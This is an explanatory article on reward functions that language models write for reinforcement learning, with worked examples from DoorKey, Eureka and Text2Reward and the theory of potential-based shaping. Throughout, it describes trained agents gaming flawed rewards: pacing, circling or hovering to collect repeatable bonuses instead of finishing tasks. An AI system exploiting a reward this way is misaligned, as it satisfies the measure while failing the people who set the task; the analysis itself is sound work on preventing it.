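# Reward functions written by language models: exploited bonuses, wrong signs and missing constraints

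## How language models write reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, and after each step a piece of code called the reward function returns a number. Training pushes the agent toward behaviour that increases the total of these numbers. People have mostly written reward functions by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said their final rewards were sub-optimal.

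Since 2023, several groups have used large language models to write reward functions. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function in Python, which researchers then use to train the agent. This often works, but sometimes the agent gets a high score without learning the intended skill. Someone then has to read the code, work out what it actually rewards, and fix it.

### The DoorKey task

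MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use as test tasks. In one, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. The official description, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this task. The agent sees only a window of 7 by 7 tiles, with three numbers per tile for the kind of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it sees into an action, and training changes the policy.

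An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. On reaching the goal the agent receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps)

and if it never gets there it receives 0. Picking up the key earns nothing and neither does unlocking the door, according to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A reward like this, which comes only on completing the task, is a sparse reward. The 8×8 version of DoorKey allows 640 steps, and *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the reward for two routes through it: 0.9747 for a direct route of 18 steps, 0.9606 for one of 28. A success on the very last step would still pay 0.1 (arithmetic). So any success beats any failure, and a quick success beats a slow one, which is about what a person would want from the task.

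Strictly, the agent maximises the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard formula, which written out is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) train their DoorKey agents with γ = 0.99 in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Measured from the start of the episode, the 18-step route then has a return of about 0.82 and the 28-step route about 0.73 (calculated here). Discounting widens the gap between the routes from 0.014 to about 0.09. The reward function and the discount factor together determine which policy is best, so anyone inspecting the code also needs to know γ.

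The sparse reward states the task correctly but is hard to learn from. An agent that starts out acting at random has to find the key, carry it to the door, open the door and cross to the goal before it receives any nonzero reward. If it unlocks the door but never reaches the goal, the episode returns zero, the same as if it had turned on the spot for 640 steps, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two episodes.

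The usual remedy is a dense reward, which pays at most or all steps, usually for apparent progress, or at least a few payments along the way. A reward that someone adds to guide learning, and that is not itself the goal, is a shaping term. This illustrative function adds one to DoorKey:

```python
# Illustrative code
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    shaped = reward                     # the task's own sparse reward
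    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and not state.get("had_key"):
        shaped += 0.2                   # shaping term, paid once
        state["had_key"] = True
    return shaped, state
```

The rewards in an episode where the agent finds the key and then runs out of time now add up to 0.2 instead of 0, before discounting, so the training algorithm has a nonzero reward to learn from.

### From a description to a trained agent

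The function above uses the interface that Wang and colleagues give their language models. Their procedure is convenient to follow because it is recent and small.

The model first receives a written description of the task and a list of what the reward code may read. For DoorKey, the code can read the current observation, the action just taken, the environment's own reward, flags for the end of the episode, and a dictionary called `info` with the agent's position, what the agent is carrying and a short text about what just happened. It can also use a dictionary called `state`, which keeps its contents from step to step within one episode, to record that it has already given the reward for the key.

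The model replies with a Python function. A validator runs it on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a closed-off space where the code can use only a few harmless built-in operations. If the function fails, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries.

Wang and colleagues then train an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they led to a better return than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. They begin with a probe run of 500 episodes and measure how often the agent completes the task. If the success rate is at least 95%, they accept the reward function. Otherwise, the language model receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any warnings from a set of simple rules, and it writes a revised function. After at most three such rounds, a fresh agent trains on the final version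 for 3,000 episodes.

Every system in this family works in roughly the same way. A language model receives a description and an interface and writes the reward function as code. An agent trains on that code, something scores the agent's behaviour, and the score goes back to the model. The systems differ most in the feedback they give the model.

### Two early patterns of feedback

The two systems that set the pattern date from 2023, and both used GPT-4.

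Eureka takes a short task description (for instance, to make a simulated ant-like robot run forward as fast as possible) and the source code of the simulated environment. A script cuts that source code down to the parts that define the state and the actions, leaving out any existing reward code. GPT-4 then writes 16 candidate reward functions, each of which must return the total reward and the value of every component. Ma and colleagues train a policy on each candidate in a fast simulator and score each policy with the benchmark's fitness function, F. They then give GPT-4 the best candidate and a "reward reflection", a text that lists the values of F and of every component at intervals during training.

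Under the accompanying instructions, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training, and bring any component that is much larger than the rest into range. GPT-4 then writes another 16 candidates, and the search runs for five iterations. With five independent runs per environment, that makes 400 generated functions for a single task (16 × 5 × 5).

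Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. However, the search picks its winner by F, the same measure used to compare that winner with the human reward, so the figure shows that the loop is good at raising F. The component values seem to matter for this. When Ma and colleagues sent back only the values of F, the average normalised score on one of their two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%.

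*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; first posted in September 2023) gives GPT-4 a more curated input. An expert describes the environment as a compact set of Python classes, such as a robot with gripper coordinates or a chair with a position and a surface. The prompt also includes some useful mathematical functions and, in one variant, the most similar solved example from a library. GPT-4 writes a dense reward function, an interpreter runs it, and any error messages go back to GPT-4 until the code runs without errors.

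After training, a person who sees videos of the agent and a learning curve, but no code, writes down what is wrong. In one case, the first policy for making an ant-like robot lie down left it the wrong way up, because the instruction hadn't specified an orientation. The user wrote that the torso "should be top down, not bottom up", and GPT-4 rewrote the reward function accordingly. Before any such feedback, the generated functions did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues report that with feedback the success rate climbed from 0 to almost 100% in fewer than three rounds, but they gave the feedback themselves and on very few tasks.

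Eureka gives the language model numbers from the training run, while Text2Reward gives it a viewer's opinion of the finished behaviour. The numbers help to locate the component that needs work and take no human time, but someone must have written F beforehand, and nobody in the automatic loop looks at the agent. A viewer needs no F and can object to something that no metric measures, but cannot identify the line of code responsible and has to watch videos again after every revision. Ma and colleagues also tried human feedback in Eureka. They taught a simulated humanoid to run from written comments alone and showed 20 people its gait next to that of the best automatic version. F measured only speed, and the humanoid trained on comments ran a bit slower, but a large majority preferred its gait.

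### Adding to a trusted reward, or replacing it

Two rather different jobs go under the name of reward design here, and they fail differently.

In the DoorKey experiments, the environment already has a sparse reward that people trust. The function receives this reward as an argument, and the language model's task is to add shaping to it. Because the sparse reward correctly defines the task, one can always delete the additions and return to it. However, nothing in the interface prevents the code from rescaling the sparse reward or leaving it out, and the agent trains on whatever number the function returns. The first thing to check in such a function is therefore whether `reward` passes through unchanged.

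In the other set-up, the language model writes the whole reward. Eureka and Text2Reward work this way, as does DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka for real robots. Wang and colleagues also do this when they move from grid worlds to simulated running and hopping, where the model writes an alternative reward from velocity, position and control effort. In all of these, the reward function contains no trusted reward. Only a separate success test measures whether the agent does what people wanted, and the agent never trains on that test.

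Ma and colleagues state this second problem formally. Let M be the environment, R a reward function, and A_M(R) the policy that a learning algorithm A produces in M when it trains on R. The aim is to write the R that makes

F(A_M(R))

as large as possible. The designer cannot optimise F directly and can only train a policy and ask for its score.

What a repair can guarantee depends on whether the language model wrote the whole reward function or only an addition to an existing one. Potential-based shaping adds guidance without changing which policy is best. This is valuable when the underlying reward is DoorKey's own. If a language model wrote the underlying reward as well, shaping preserves the best policy under a reward that nobody has checked.

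The task also determines how well a success test can judge an agent's behavior. In DoorKey, the test only has to check whether the agent reached the goal. For opening a cabinet, Eureka's test, F, checks whether the door has moved past a certain position. Xie and colleagues note that a robot can open a cabinet by the handle or by the edge of the door, and that using the handle is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A test of the door's position scores both methods the same. Running and hopping have no natural point of success, so Wang and colleagues have to judge those agents by their average return.

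### Exploits, crashes and failures to learn

An exploit is behaviour that earns a high reward from the generated reward function while failing the intended task. Two other kinds of failure can look like exploits but need different fixes.

One kind of failure is code that does not run. Text2Reward used error messages to cut the share of faulty functions from 10% to near zero. Eureka relied on generating 16 candidates, at least one of which always ran. Current models rarely produce such code when given a full description of the interface. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 produced a total of 156 functions, and none were rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 attempts rejected, mostly because the validator could find no function in the reply or because the code imported a forbidden library. A crash wastes little more than a call to the model because it shows up before any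 agent has trained.

The other is a sound reward that the agent fails to learn from. DoorKey's own sparse reward is the clearest example. On the 8×8 grid, agents trained on it alone completed the task 2.3% of the time after 3,000 episodes and 4.7% after 4,500. With human-written shaping, the same algorithm reached 100%. The sparse reward is sound because its best policy is to solve the task quickly, but the agents never found that policy.

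A low F(A_M(R)) has two possible causes. Either the algorithm did not find a policy that does well on R, or it found one and R rewarded the wrong behaviour. Only the second is an exploit. The success rate cannot distinguish the two, so one also has to check the return under R. Because the language model chose the scale of R, that return is best compared with what a successful episode would earn under the same function. In the illustrative code above, the rewards for an 18-step solution add up to about 1.17 before discounting, while those for an agent that picks up the key and then wanders until time runs out add up to 0.2. That agent has failed, but the function ranks its behaviour far below success, so more training or better guidance may be enough. If wandering had earned 1.5, more than the successful solution, further training would only have reinforced it.

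## Why a shaping term can change the best policy

An added reward changes which policy is best when the agent can collect more of it through some unintended behaviour than through the intended behaviour, and the surplus outweighs the reward for the task. This can happen in two basic ways. The agent may be able to earn the same bonus repeatedly by moving in a loop, or it may lose future bonuses by finishing the task.

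How much such bonuses add up to depends heavily on γ. If an agent can collect a payment c on its first step and again every k steps for ever, the return from those payments is

c + γ^k c + γ^(2k) c + … = c / (1 − γ^k)

Wang and colleagues use γ = 0.99 for DoorKey. With that discount factor, a bonus given at every step has a discounted total of 100 times its size, and a bonus given at every second step about 50 times. A bonus that looks tiny in the code can therefore outweigh the reward for the whole task.

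### Loops that pay

Suppose a robot stands 1 metre from a goal and moves 0.1 metres per step. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. Someone adds a bonus for getting closer:

```python
# Illustrative code
progress = state["old_distance"] - distance
shaped = reward + max(0.0, progress)
state["old_distance"] = distance
```

The `max` is there to prevent the agent from losing reward on a detour. But it also lets the agent step back without penalty and then earn the same 0.1 again.

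If the robot walks straight to the goal, it collects ten bonuses of 0.1, worth 0.956 after discounting, and the goal reward on the tenth step, worth 0.99⁹ or about 0.914. The total return is about 1.87. If it steps forward and back forever, it collects 0.1 on every second step, and the return is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) or about 5.03, well over twice the return from walking to the goal.

The robot can do even better by walking nine steps toward the goal, collecting a bonus on each, and then pacing one step short of the goal. This gives a return of about 5.41 (arithmetic). Someone watching a short video might well think the robot had nearly learned the task.

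Pacing from the start overtakes the straight walk at step 47, so an episode limit helps only if it ends the episode before then. A larger goal reward would also help, but by calculation it would have to exceed about 4.87 to make stepping into the goal better than pacing in front of it.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into a loop of this kind when training an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A bicycle can't step backward, so the agent circled instead of pacing back and forth. Each lap brought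 it closer to the goal by the circle's diameter, 40 to 100 metres, and then took it the same distance away, so it kept earning reward without making overall progress.

Klassen reduces the case to a row of states in which every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If a move in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward earns 2 in total and a step back earns −1. Each forward-and-back pair therefore adds 1. Because rewards are not discounted, repeating the pair eventually earns more than any goal reward.

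Lecturers tell a similar story about robot soccer. The designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the agent stayed beside the ball, touching it repeatedly and never trying to score. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999), a first-hand account of a simulated soccer team, describes a scoring scheme that would have prevented this failure, though it does not report the failure itself. The team evolved its players' programs and scored each program over a whole game. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking it in hundredths, and goals in whole points, and the result of the match counted most. The kicking score was capped, so no amount of kicking could be worth as much as a goal. A bonus given for every touch has no such cap unless someone codes one.

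### Finishing that costs

Now take a robot arm that has to move its gripper to an object and grasp it. Here the generated function is the whole reward:

```python
# Illustrative code
r = 0.9 if distance < 0.05 else 0.0   # close to the object
if success:
    r = 10.0                          # success also ends the episode
```

The agent receives the success bonus of 10 only once, because grasping the object ends the episode. If it hovers next to the object instead, it receives 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. The bonus is 11 times the reward for one step of hovering, but twelve steps of hovering are already worth more than an immediate grasp. The bonus would have to exceed 90 for finishing to be the better choice.

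Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, derive the general rule for a simple reward that pays one amount, r_g, for reaching the goal and another, r_∞, for every other step. The goal is worth reaching only if

r_g > r_∞ / (1 − γ)

When r_g is smaller than that, the best policy moves at random except near the goal, where it steers away. In the gripper example, the ordinary reward is available only close to the object, so the agent has a reason to approach the object but not to grasp it.

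The rule also means that one can't judge such code without knowing γ. At γ = 0.9, hovering is worth 9, and the same function makes grasping the best policy. Hovering overtakes grasping once γ rises above 0.91 (arithmetic). Someone who copies a working reward function into a training set-up with a higher discount factor can therefore create this exploit without changing the function.

A time limit changes the exploit. If the episode stops after 100 steps and the agent can tell how many steps remain, its best policy is to hover for 99 steps and grasp the object on the last one, for a return of about 60 (arithmetic). A success test that ignores time would then record a perfect success rate.

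The gripper function rewards being in a good position. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with rewarding an improvement in position. An agent already next to the object can't get much closer, so rewarding improvement would remove most of the reason to hover. But the walking robot's bonus also rewarded improvement, and it created a loop because the robot could undo its progress without penalty and then make it again. To avoid both problems, the function has to penalize lost progress at the same rate as it rewards gains.

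### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what that matching rate is. First give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising the state is. For the walking robot, minus the distance to the goal would do. Then, on each step from a state s to a state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

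to the environment's own reward R. The theorem is that a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. This holds for every choice of Φ, including foolish ones.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a policy takes the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second, multiplied by γ, contributes −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The second bracket also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels against the third, and so on down the line. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

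γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the shaping rewards over an endless episode sum to −Φ(s₀). Because the agent's choices don't affect its starting state, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and a policy that was ahead by 0.3 is still ahead by 0.3. When the next state depends partly on chance, the terms still cancel along every possible path, and therefore also on average.

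When an episode ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is left over, and code usually removes it by setting the potential of a final state to zero. Klassen notes that without discounting, the theorem needs a final state that the agent can't leave and where it earns no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state. The formula for the shift also requires this state to have a potential of zero.

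For the walking robot, Φ is minus the distance, so the starting potential is −1 and, after the cancellation, every behaviour should gain exactly 1. The table gives returns calculated for this report with γ = 0.99.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With the `max` bonus | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk ten steps to the goal | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Stand still for ever | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
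| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| Walk nine steps, then pace | 0 | 5.41 | 1.00 |

The potential-based term could mislead someone who inspects the code by hand. It gives a reward of 0.109 for the first step forward and -0.09 for the step back, so the pair has a small positive total and looks like a loop the agent could exploit. But standing still gives 0.01 per step, which comes to the same discounted total over two steps. Whether a loop benefits the agent depends on how its reward compares with that of the other things the agent could do in the same time, not with zero.

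The same cancellation works from any state, not only the first. If Q(s, a) is the return an agent expects from taking action a in state s and then following its policy, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the amount subtracted depends only on the state, so the best action in each state stays the best. Klassen adds that the formula holds for every policy, not only optimal ones. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return under R + F also falls 0.05 short under R.

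Φ has to depend only on the state, though. If it also depends on the action, shaping subtracts a different amount from each action's value, and the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it picks the best one. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn arbitrary advice, such as "go right or down", into a potential that the agent learns during training. They argued that if the learned potential started at zero, the agent would have nothing to add back. Behboudian and colleagues showed that starting at zero is not enough, and that the method can make an agent settle on a worse policy. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used helpful advice, which did speed up learning. Behboudian and colleagues' corrected version preserved the best policy but no longer made learning faster. They instead proposed a method that leaves the reward unchanged and lets the advice influence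 the agent's choice of actions early in training, then reduces that influence to zero.

### Terms that are not differences of potentials

The theorem's converse is easy to overstate. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential-based form is also necessary, because any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* likewise state that the result assumes one can freely choose how the environment moves from state to state.

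So a potential-based term leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Any other term changes the best policy for at least one combination of moves and rewards, though that may not be the environment one is working in.

An example worked out for this report shows how such an environment can arise. Take two routes that start in the same state, end in the same state and have the same number of steps. A potential-based term adds the same total to both, because the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Suppose instead that a term adds Δ more to route A than to route B, and that the agent must choose between them in an environment whose own reward is Δ/2 higher for route B. Route B is then the best choice under the environment's own reward, but adding the shaping term puts route A ahead by Δ/2.

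The walking robot's bonus fails this comparison because it gives different totals to two sequences of actions that start and end in the same place. One step forward and one step back earn 0.1, while two steps of standing still earn nothing. If the task were to hold still, and doing so for those two steps earned a reward of 0.05, the bonus would make pacing the better choice.

This comparison is a quick way to check code. If two equally long routes have the same start and end but different shaping totals, the term is not potential-based. Whether it does harm depends on the task, and a small change to the task can make the same bonus harmless. In a corridor where the robot can only go forward or wait, there is no loop, and walking to the goal is still best. If the robot can go back but the goal reward is 5 instead of 1, the loop exists but isn't worth taking (arithmetic).

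The 0.2 that an agent earned once for picking up the key in DoorKey also isn't a difference of potentials, because nothing later subtracts it. In principle, it could favor a route that reaches the key sooner but takes more steps overall. But solving the task in 19 steps instead of 18 lowers the return by about 0.009, and getting the key one step earlier raises it by only about 0.002 (arithmetic). The agent would have to get the key about five steps sooner to make up for one extra step, and there are few ways to do that in an 8 by 8 grid.

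Andre and Teller's scoring was not a difference of potentials either. It could still break ties between teams that did equally well in goals and results, but it could not rank a team that kicked a lot above a team that won.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result from reward changes that are safe in all tasks to every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Using this description requires knowing which policies are optimal, and people who use shaping mostly don't know that yet. The potential-based form is useful because it works without this knowledge.

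### Learning speed

The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy sooner, or at all. For example, a potential that is the same in every state satisfies the theorem's conditions but gives the agent no information about where to go.

There is an ideal choice of Φ. Let V*(s) be the highest return that any policy can achieve from state s. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show what happens if one sets Φ equal to V*. The expected shaped reward for an action is then

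Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. This is zero for the best action and negative for every other. The agent learns of a mistake on the very step where it makes one, and doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode to find out. Of course, anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate.

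Ng and colleagues made such estimates by hand. Klassen describes one of their test tasks, a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets roughly 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set Φ to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that value. In another task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, much as a DoorKey agent has to fetch the key and open the door first. The potential rose with each flag collected. Ng and colleagues report in their abstract that potentials like these can reduce learning time substantially.

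Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of Q for every state and action and correct these estimates during learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses Φ for its initial estimates. In such algorithms, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it until experience corrects the estimates. The proof concerns algorithms that start from such estimates, so it doesn't apply directly to PPO.

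Distance to the goal is a common first choice for a shaping term, but it can mislead the agent. Matignon and colleagues studied a maze in which the agent's reward was minus the squared distance to the goal, ignoring walls. After a few trials the agent had learned to prefer squares nearer the goal, and it rarely got out of dead ends that pointed toward the goal. That reward was not potential-based, so the theorem didn't apply to it. But a potential that ignores walls would also lead an agent into those dead ends early in training, even though the route around the wall remained the best policy throughout. In DoorKey, the distance to the green square has the same flaw while the door is locked.

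### When the underlying reward is wrong

A shaping term that meets the theorem's conditions leaves the best policy of the underlying reward unchanged, even if that policy exploits a flaw in the reward. The best policy may be such an exploit when a language model wrote the whole reward function.

With the gripper function, for example, an agent next to the object gets a return of 90 from hovering and 10 from grasping immediately. Suppose someone tries to encourage grasping by adding a potential that increases as the gripper closes around the object. If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, this adds −Φ(s₀) to both returns, so hovering stays ahead by 80 however large the potential is. Making grasping the best policy requires changing the 0.9 or the 10.

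## Finding bonuses that can be collected over and over

Generated reward functions sometimes contain a bonus that an agent can collect without end. Wang and colleagues report a case from the 8×8 DoorKey grid, where a language model wrote a function that added 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, accumulating a high generated reward but completing the task only about 5% of the time.

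The case comes from a study of 13 environments. Nine are MiniGrid worlds, and the other four are simulated robots: two arms that reach for a target and two bodies that run or hop. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward functions for the main experiments, and all agents learned with PPO. Wang and colleagues compared five conditions:

- the environment's own reward
- a generated function exactly as the model first wrote it ("one-shot")
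- a generated function that the model could revise after probe runs
- human-written shaping
- a generic bonus for unfamiliar observations

Most conditions had ten runs with different random seeds, and each one-shot run used a newly generated reward function. The success rates below cover the last 100 training episodes.

Wang and colleagues also examined how the one-shot functions failed and found two recurring errors. One was reward flooding, where small per-step rewards add up to more than the reward for completing the task, as with the circling agent. The other was misreading the environment, such as confusing MiniGrid's action numbers. More rarely, the bonuses seemed too small to guide the agent, though this was hard to distinguish from a simple failure to learn. The audit was qualitative, so we can't tell from it how common each error is.

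### What 0.02 per step is worth

With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 0.02 per step is worth 2.0.

Suppose the agent goes to the goal instead, arrives on step 30 and receives a reward of 1. The 30 forward bonuses are worth 0.52 after discounting and the goal is worth 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, for a total of about 1.27. DoorKey's own formula gives 0.96 rather than 1 at step 30, which makes finishing slightly worse still. The episode limit doesn't fix the problem, because the discounted total from circling overtakes that of the direct route at step 100 and the standard 8×8 grid allows 640 steps.

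Matignon and colleagues' rule for when a goal is worth reaching also gives the largest payment c that is safe here. The agent earns c on the step into the goal as well, so that step pays c plus the goal reward G, and finishing is better only if

c < G(1 − γ) / γ

For G = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.0101, so 0.02 is roughly twice what it should be at most. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the route, so a goal 300 steps away has the same limit as one 30 steps away if G is the same.

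So far we have assumed that every step earns the bonus, but that may not be true of the circling agent. Wang and colleagues describe the bonus in one place as given per forward step and in another as given for every forward action, and they don't print the function. If the code checks only which action the agent chose, the agent can push against a wall and earn 0.02 every time. If the code checks that the agent has moved, the agent has to keep turning to stay inside the grid, and turns earn nothing. Circling a 2 by 2 block of tiles takes one turn for every forward move, while going around the edge of a 4 by 4 block takes one turn for every three forward moves.

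The table shows how this changes the comparison if the bonus is 0.02, the goal is worth 1 on step 30, and the same share of steps earns the bonus on both routes (arithmetic).

| Steps that earn the bonus | Circling for ever | Reaching the goal | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 1.27 | 0.010 |
| Three in four | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.013 |
| Two in three | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.015 |
| One in two | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.020 |
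| One in three | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.030 |

If half the steps earn the bonus, circling and finishing earn almost the same reward. Circling in wide loops earns comfortably more than finishing, but an agent that has to turn more often than it moves would earn more by finishing.

A bonus below the break-even value can still cause problems, because an untrained agent finds it long before it finds the goal. It can also obscure other rewards. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move a point to a target. At each step, the agent received a constant bonus minus its distance from the target. Over ten seeds, agents learned better with a bonus of 1 than with a bonus of 10. Turcato and colleagues attribute this to the larger constant making the difference in reward between good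 and bad positions small relative to the total reward. But if reaching the target ended the episode, the larger bonus also gave the agent more reason to stay away, so the result may reflect both effects.

### How uneven generated shaping is

Some of the many reward functions besides the circling one worked very well. Wang and colleagues report these success rates in five of the grid worlds, in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

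| Environment | No shaping | One-shot generated shaping | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

On the larger DoorKey grid, the success rates of ten runs averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. The highest standard deviation mathematically possible for ten rates with that average is about 52 points, so most runs must have ended near 0% or near 100%.

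On DoorKey, an agent's success depended mostly on its reward function. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same generated function, success had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When they kept the training seed fixed and changed the function, it was 47.5 points. They then trained every combination of five functions and five seeds, and the function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. So if a DoorKey agent fails, retraining with the same function probably won't help much. On KeyCorridor the estimate was 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%, which is too wide to support the same conclusion.

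*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) similarly describes automated reward design as a "high-variance problem, where the average-case candidate fails", and recommends several runs to find a good candidate.

A better prompt and a stronger model may help, but they don't remove the problem. Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt that listed every action and every field the code could read, and advised the model to avoid rewards that accumulate. These are the one-shot results:

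| Model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 ± 41.8 | 52.1 ± 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 ± 28.1 | 84.2 ± 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 ± 1.6 | 62.7 ± 39.9 |

DeepSeek's reward functions were almost perfect on DoorKey but unreliable on the other task, so its success on DoorKey is weak evidence that it will write good reward functions for a new task.

None of these success rates proves an exploit on its own. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did worse with generated shaping than with none, but on FourRooms they did even worse with human-written shaping, so added rewards can hurt on that task whoever writes them. On BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent also has to move a ball out of the way, no condition got above 0.8% success, so the task may be too hard. Even when agents earn a high return from the generated reward but rarely succeed, someone still has to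 find the reward term they are collecting.

### Reading the code term by term

Yang and colleagues point out that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. It therefore makes sense to list every positive term, however small, and check whether the agent can earn it more than once. If it can, the reviewer can compare the value of collecting the term forever with the value of finishing the task.

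Here is a function for DoorKey with several such terms:

```python
# Illustrative code
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    has_key = info["carrying_type"] == "key"
    x = info["agent_pos"][0]
    shaped = reward
    if action == 2:                      # move forward
        shaped += 0.02
    if action == 3 and has_key:          # pick up
        shaped += 0.2
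    if has_key:
        shaped += 0.01
    if x > state.get("best_x", 0):       # further right than before
        shaped += 0.05
        state["best_x"] = x
    return shaped, state
```

| Term | Can the agent earn it again? | Most it can be worth at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for moving forward | Yes, at every step | 2.00 |
| 0.2 for picking up the key | Yes, at every step | 20.00 |
| 0.01 for holding the key | Yes, at every step | 1.00 |
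| 0.05 for a new column | Once per column, of which there are eight | Under 0.40 |

The bonus for picking up the key is the worst of them, although it seems to reward a single event. The code only checks that the agent chose "pick up" and is holding a key, so an agent that already has the key can collect the bonus again every time it chooses "pick up".

The terms also need to be checked together, by comparing the limit with the most the agent can earn per step from all the terms it can keep collecting. An agent that pushes against a wall with the key in its hand earns both 0.02 and 0.01 per step, for an endless return of 3.0. Two bonuses of 0.006 each would pass the DoorKey test separately but fail it if the agent could collect both on every step.

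The limit can change during an episode. DoorKey's goal reward falls over time and is 0.55 after 320 of the 640 steps. At that point, a repeatable bonus of 0.006 per step is enough to make finishing the worse choice (arithmetic). An agent that takes longer to find the goal therefore has less reason to finish.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a generated function that is close to the limit. It paid 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key. After a 500-episode probe run, agents succeeded 29% of the time. Wang and colleagues blame the holding bonus for reward flooding. Their suspicion is reasonable, but collecting 0.01 per step forever has a discounted value of 1.0, about the same as the goal, so holding the key forever could at best narrowly beat finishing. We can't tell from the probe result whether the agents were exploiting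 the bonus or still learning.

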